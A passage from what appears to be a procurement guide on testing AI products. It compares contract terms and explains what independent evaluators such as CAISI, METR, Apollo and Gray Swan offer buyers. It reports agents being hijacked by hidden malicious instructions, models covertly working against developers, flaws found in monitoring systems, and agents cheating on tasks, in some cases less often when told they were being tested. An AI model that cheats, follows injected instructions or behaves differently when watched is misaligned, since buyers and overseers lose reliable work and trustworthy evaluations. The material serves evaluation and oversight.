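|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard commercial terms | Whatever the developer publishes | Customer must judge whether outputs suit its use | At least 60 days before a public model retires | Customer can leave at any time |
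| US M-25-21 (high-impact uses) | Agency writes its own impact assessment | Agency must test before use, with black-box access if necessary | Agency monitors the system | Agency must stop uses that don't comply |
| US M-26-04 (language models) | Four minimum items, more on request | None required, but agencies can ask for the vendor's results | Agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
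| US GSA clause | Documentation on request | Agency may run its own benchmarks on the deployed system | 30 or 15 days' access to a successor if reasonable efforts allow; 7 days to report weakened safeguards | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |
| EU AI Act | Model documentation for firms that build on the model | Seller tests high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Developer keeps its documentation up to date | Buyer suspends dangerous high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
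| EU model clauses (optional, full version) | Technical documents, instructions and logs | Supplier tests before delivery; buyer can audit | Supplier keeps its documents up to date | Left to the main contract |
| UK model services contract | Test plan, test data and results | Supplier tests while the buyer's witnesses watch | Outside the testing schedule | Buyer withholds the certificate and payment |
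| Canadian directive | Department publishes an impact assessment | Department tests before launch and keeps a right to test for audits and investigations | Department updates its assessment when the system changes | Left to the contract |

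## Independent and shared testing

A contract can give an agency the right to test a model, but many buyers have nobody who can design the test and grade the answers. They could instead use results from government institutes, nonprofits and security companies. Some of these testers get far more access to models than any customer does, and they publish some of their findings for free.

### The American and British institutes

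The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry. Both focus on dangers to the public, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In August 2024 CAISI, then under another name, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major models before and after release. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind during 2025. These arrangements are voluntary, and so is the American request of June 2026 to see new models 30 days before general release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions a White House accord whose signatories promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

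The institutes often see things a customer can't. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer, and found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a way to take control of the agent could have run its computer remotely and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws for every customer within one business day, without anyone having to refuse the product first.

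A hospital choosing a note-writing assistant will find less to use in the institutes' published work. OpenAI says outside assessments of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Buyers mostly see a summary of such results in the developer's own safety document. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. That is encouraging, but the institute gives many of its results without naming the models, so buyers can't use those results to choose one.

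CAISI's 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek names the models it covers. In it, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. This should matter a great deal to an agency that wants an assistant to read incoming email. CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in selling American AI, but DeepSeek's weights are public, so a sceptical buyer could have someone repeat the test. The UK AI Security Institute also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations, and a buyer with one good programmer can use it to run its own test cases.

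### Evaluators inside the developers

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use.

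In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic announced its first team on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it introduces in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

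| Evaluator and host | People and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it handles them | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
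| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | METR publishes, subject to OpenAI's rules on confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

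Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised the lack of a veto. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. That is reasonable when a report describes an unfixed security flaw, but the delay can last longer than a buyer's tender.

The OpenAI pilot falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see models' raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about any internal-only model. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce about the models that customers can't test. The unredacted findings go to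 a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

Apollo has agreed not to publish what OpenAI's employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This limit prevents an evaluator from reporting rumors as fact, but it could also keep out warnings like the one Veterans Affairs staff gave about their record system. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. It may be the most useful term in the agreement for a buyer, because readers who know what is missing can give less weight to the rest.

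### The speed of Anthropic's research

Through its work at Anthropic, METR has already learned something that a customer could not have found out about how much AI is speeding up the development of new AI.

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Less than two" was literally true, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

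METR spent eleven weeks assessing how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores and training data that Anthropic doesn't release. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The team wasn't unanimous, and one version of the estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included other developers' models.

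Suppose a hospital had tried to check the August statement. It could have prompted Claude for a year without learning how fast Anthropic's next model was coming along. It could have plotted the published scores of released models, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that those alone are compatible with a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The change of pace shows up clearly only with the unreleased models added. (METR had their scores but never tried the models themselves.)

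The hospital's notes may still have been right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also says they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than anything it had observed. The timing is consistent with METR having had some influence, but Anthropic had the same data all along and might have reached this view anyway.

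Readers can't check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up their AI R&D. The assessment lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Customers still have to rely on trust, though trusting METR is better than trusting Anthropic because METR has no models to sell.

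### Gray Swan's ranking of cheating agents

Other independent results are easier for a buyer to use. In early December 2026, Gray Swan, whose attacks appear in OpenAI's safety document for Astra, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The results include how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
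| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The results include two Google models, one of which cheated almost eight times as often as the other. The developer's name is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave, and a vendor that switched from the better Google model to the worse one to save money could greatly change how its product behaves. A buyer should ask which model a product runs on and write the answer into the contract.

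The figures are rates in scenarios that Gray Swan designed, so a buyer also needs to know how often its own work resembles them. Suppose the benefits agency lets an agent close 100,000 routine cases a month, and one in 1,000 offers a tempting way to fake the work. If the tracker's rates carried over to those 100 cases, the best model would fake about one a month and the worst about 63. If one case in ten were tempting, the best model would fake 80 and the worst 6,280. Gray Swan can't know which proportion is closer to the agency's, but the agency could find out by reading a sample of its cases.

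Small gaps between models deserve less attention than large ones. Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is about fivefold. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2's cheating fell by about the same factor after one added sentence told it that it was in a benchmark, so a difference in how well the two models recognise a test might explain their whole gap. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much harder to explain this way. The test also used only 25 scenarios. If they were a random sample of tempting tasks, a model that cheated in none of them could still cheat in up to about 11% of similar tasks, however many times Gray Swan had repeated each scenario.

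The tracker is useful for shortening the list of candidates and choosing what to test next. An agency that still wants a model near the bottom should build several tempting cases into its own test. For a model near the top, it should still include a few, because the agency's product will come with instructions and tools that Gray Swan never tried. The tracker does not measure whether a scribe invents allergies.

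A buyer can also make a mistake by testing less because someone else has tested. In the earlier example, a hospital had $1 million at stake and a 10% chance of a serious fault, and it expected a $40,000 test to save it $50,000. If the hospital lowers its estimate of that chance to 5% after seeing a good public result, the expected saving drops to $25,000, which is less than the test costs. Skipping the test would be sensible if the public test had covered the same fault in the same product.

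### Testing together

Buyers can also share the work, which suits products that vary from hospital to hospital. Suppose 20 hospitals each spend $15,000 to check 150 draft notes from the same assistant, at $100 a note. A hospital that finds no invented allergies knows only that its own rate is probably below 2%. If none of the 20 finds any, the average rate across them is probably below 0.1%, a result that would have cost one hospital $300,000.

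One hospital could still have bad settings that don't show up in the average. If that hospital had a rate of 2%, a test on its own 150 notes would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. At 1%, the chance would be 78%. A central laboratory checking 3,000 notes with one standard setup could not find a fault caused only by that hospital's settings. So hospitals that pool their money should keep running part of the test at each site.

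Buyers don't have to write every test from scratch. Stanford researchers built MedHELM, a public framework for testing language models on medical work, based on a list of 121 tasks that they defined with 29 clinicians. As with other public tests, models may have already seen the published cases, so a group of hospitals would do better to borrow the task list and write private cases for it. US federal agencies also have a shared place to test models. Since August 2025, GSA's USAi platform has let them try several developers' models at no charge. An agency can use it to reject an unsuitable model, but if it buys a vendor's finished product, it will still have to test what the vendor added.

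Buyers have more bargaining power when they purchase together. Canada Health Infoway's scribe programme funds licences for up to 10,000 clinicians, who could not have negotiated as strongly one clinic at a time. A buying group can put one testing clause into the common contract and require the vendor to send every member the same notice of changes.

Accreditation might reach hospitals that don't belong to a group. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to ask vendors for evidence of validation, check products locally, keep monitoring them, and report AI-related safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them. The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate. But hospitals may skip testing partly because they believe nobody requires it, and an accreditor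 is well placed to change that. Reporting could matter even more than testing, because rare faults that each clinic takes for a doctor's mistake might be easier to recognize when reports from many clinics are combined.

### Asking for independent evidence in a tender

A tender should name the hazard that independent testing must cover. If it requires only "independent testing", a vendor could submit a government evaluation of whether the underlying model can help build a weapon. A tender for an AI scribe could instead require the rates of invented and omitted allergies in consultations that neither the vendor nor the developer had seen.

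It should also ask for enough detail to judge the result:

- the exact model version, product settings and test dates
- who chose the cases, who marked them and who paid
- the number of cases and failures, including runs the tester discarded
- what access the tester requested and didn't get
- what the developer removed from the report.

Transluce plans to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and a buyer could request the same format in a tender. To help ensure independence, the buyer could also adopt Anthropic's criterion that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

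Few scribe vendors will have such a report ready, and a small company may not be able to afford one. The buyer can instead appoint a laboratory and test in two rounds. With five bidders and $100 a note, checking 3,000 notes from each would cost $1.5 million. Checking 300 from each and then 3,000 from the preferred bidder would cost $450,000. The first round would miss some rare faults, but in the second the laboratory would look for them in the product the buyer is about to accept.

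### How far to trust the evaluators

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

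The point about authority seems right. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and an evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to be lenient. Evaluators must also take some of a company's answers on trust, so a developer determined to mislead them might succeed. The point about independence is weaker than it looks, because METR has so far been willing to criticise Anthropic. In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access after that. But we can't tell from one case what would happen if METR's findings threatened a major product launch.

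METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than many auditors. It relies on donations, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no payment for these assessments, though it accepts access to the models and free use of them. Transluce isn't accepting payment either. Goodfire's position is less clear, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. A buyer should treat Goodfire's findings as help with OpenAI's engineering, which may be excellent, rather than as an audit.

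Evaluators don't have to depend on a model's developer when its weights are public. METR assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement. For closed models, most tests that need no special permission are ones a customer could also run, such as Gray Swan's.

The evaluators' reports also describe models, while a hospital buys a product with a vendor's instructions, filters and connections around the model. A national institute could rate a model safe and the hospital's assistant could still send referrals to a clinic that doesn't exist. Even full access at the developer would not reveal that fault. The hospital's 300 consultations, in turn, would never have shown that Anthropic's research was speeding up. Buyers should still base the decision to accept a product mostly on their own tests, and use outside evidence to decide which products and developers are worth testing.

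Outside results also go out of date, sometimes before publication. Transluce's pilot will run until about mid-January, and OpenAI will then review the report before its release. By then, a customer may be using a different model from those Transluce studied. Findings about how a company works should last longer than a model's score. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic has fixed them, later models will also run under better monitoring. A buyer can specify in the tender that a score counts only for the version tested and that the vendor must repeat the test when that version changes.
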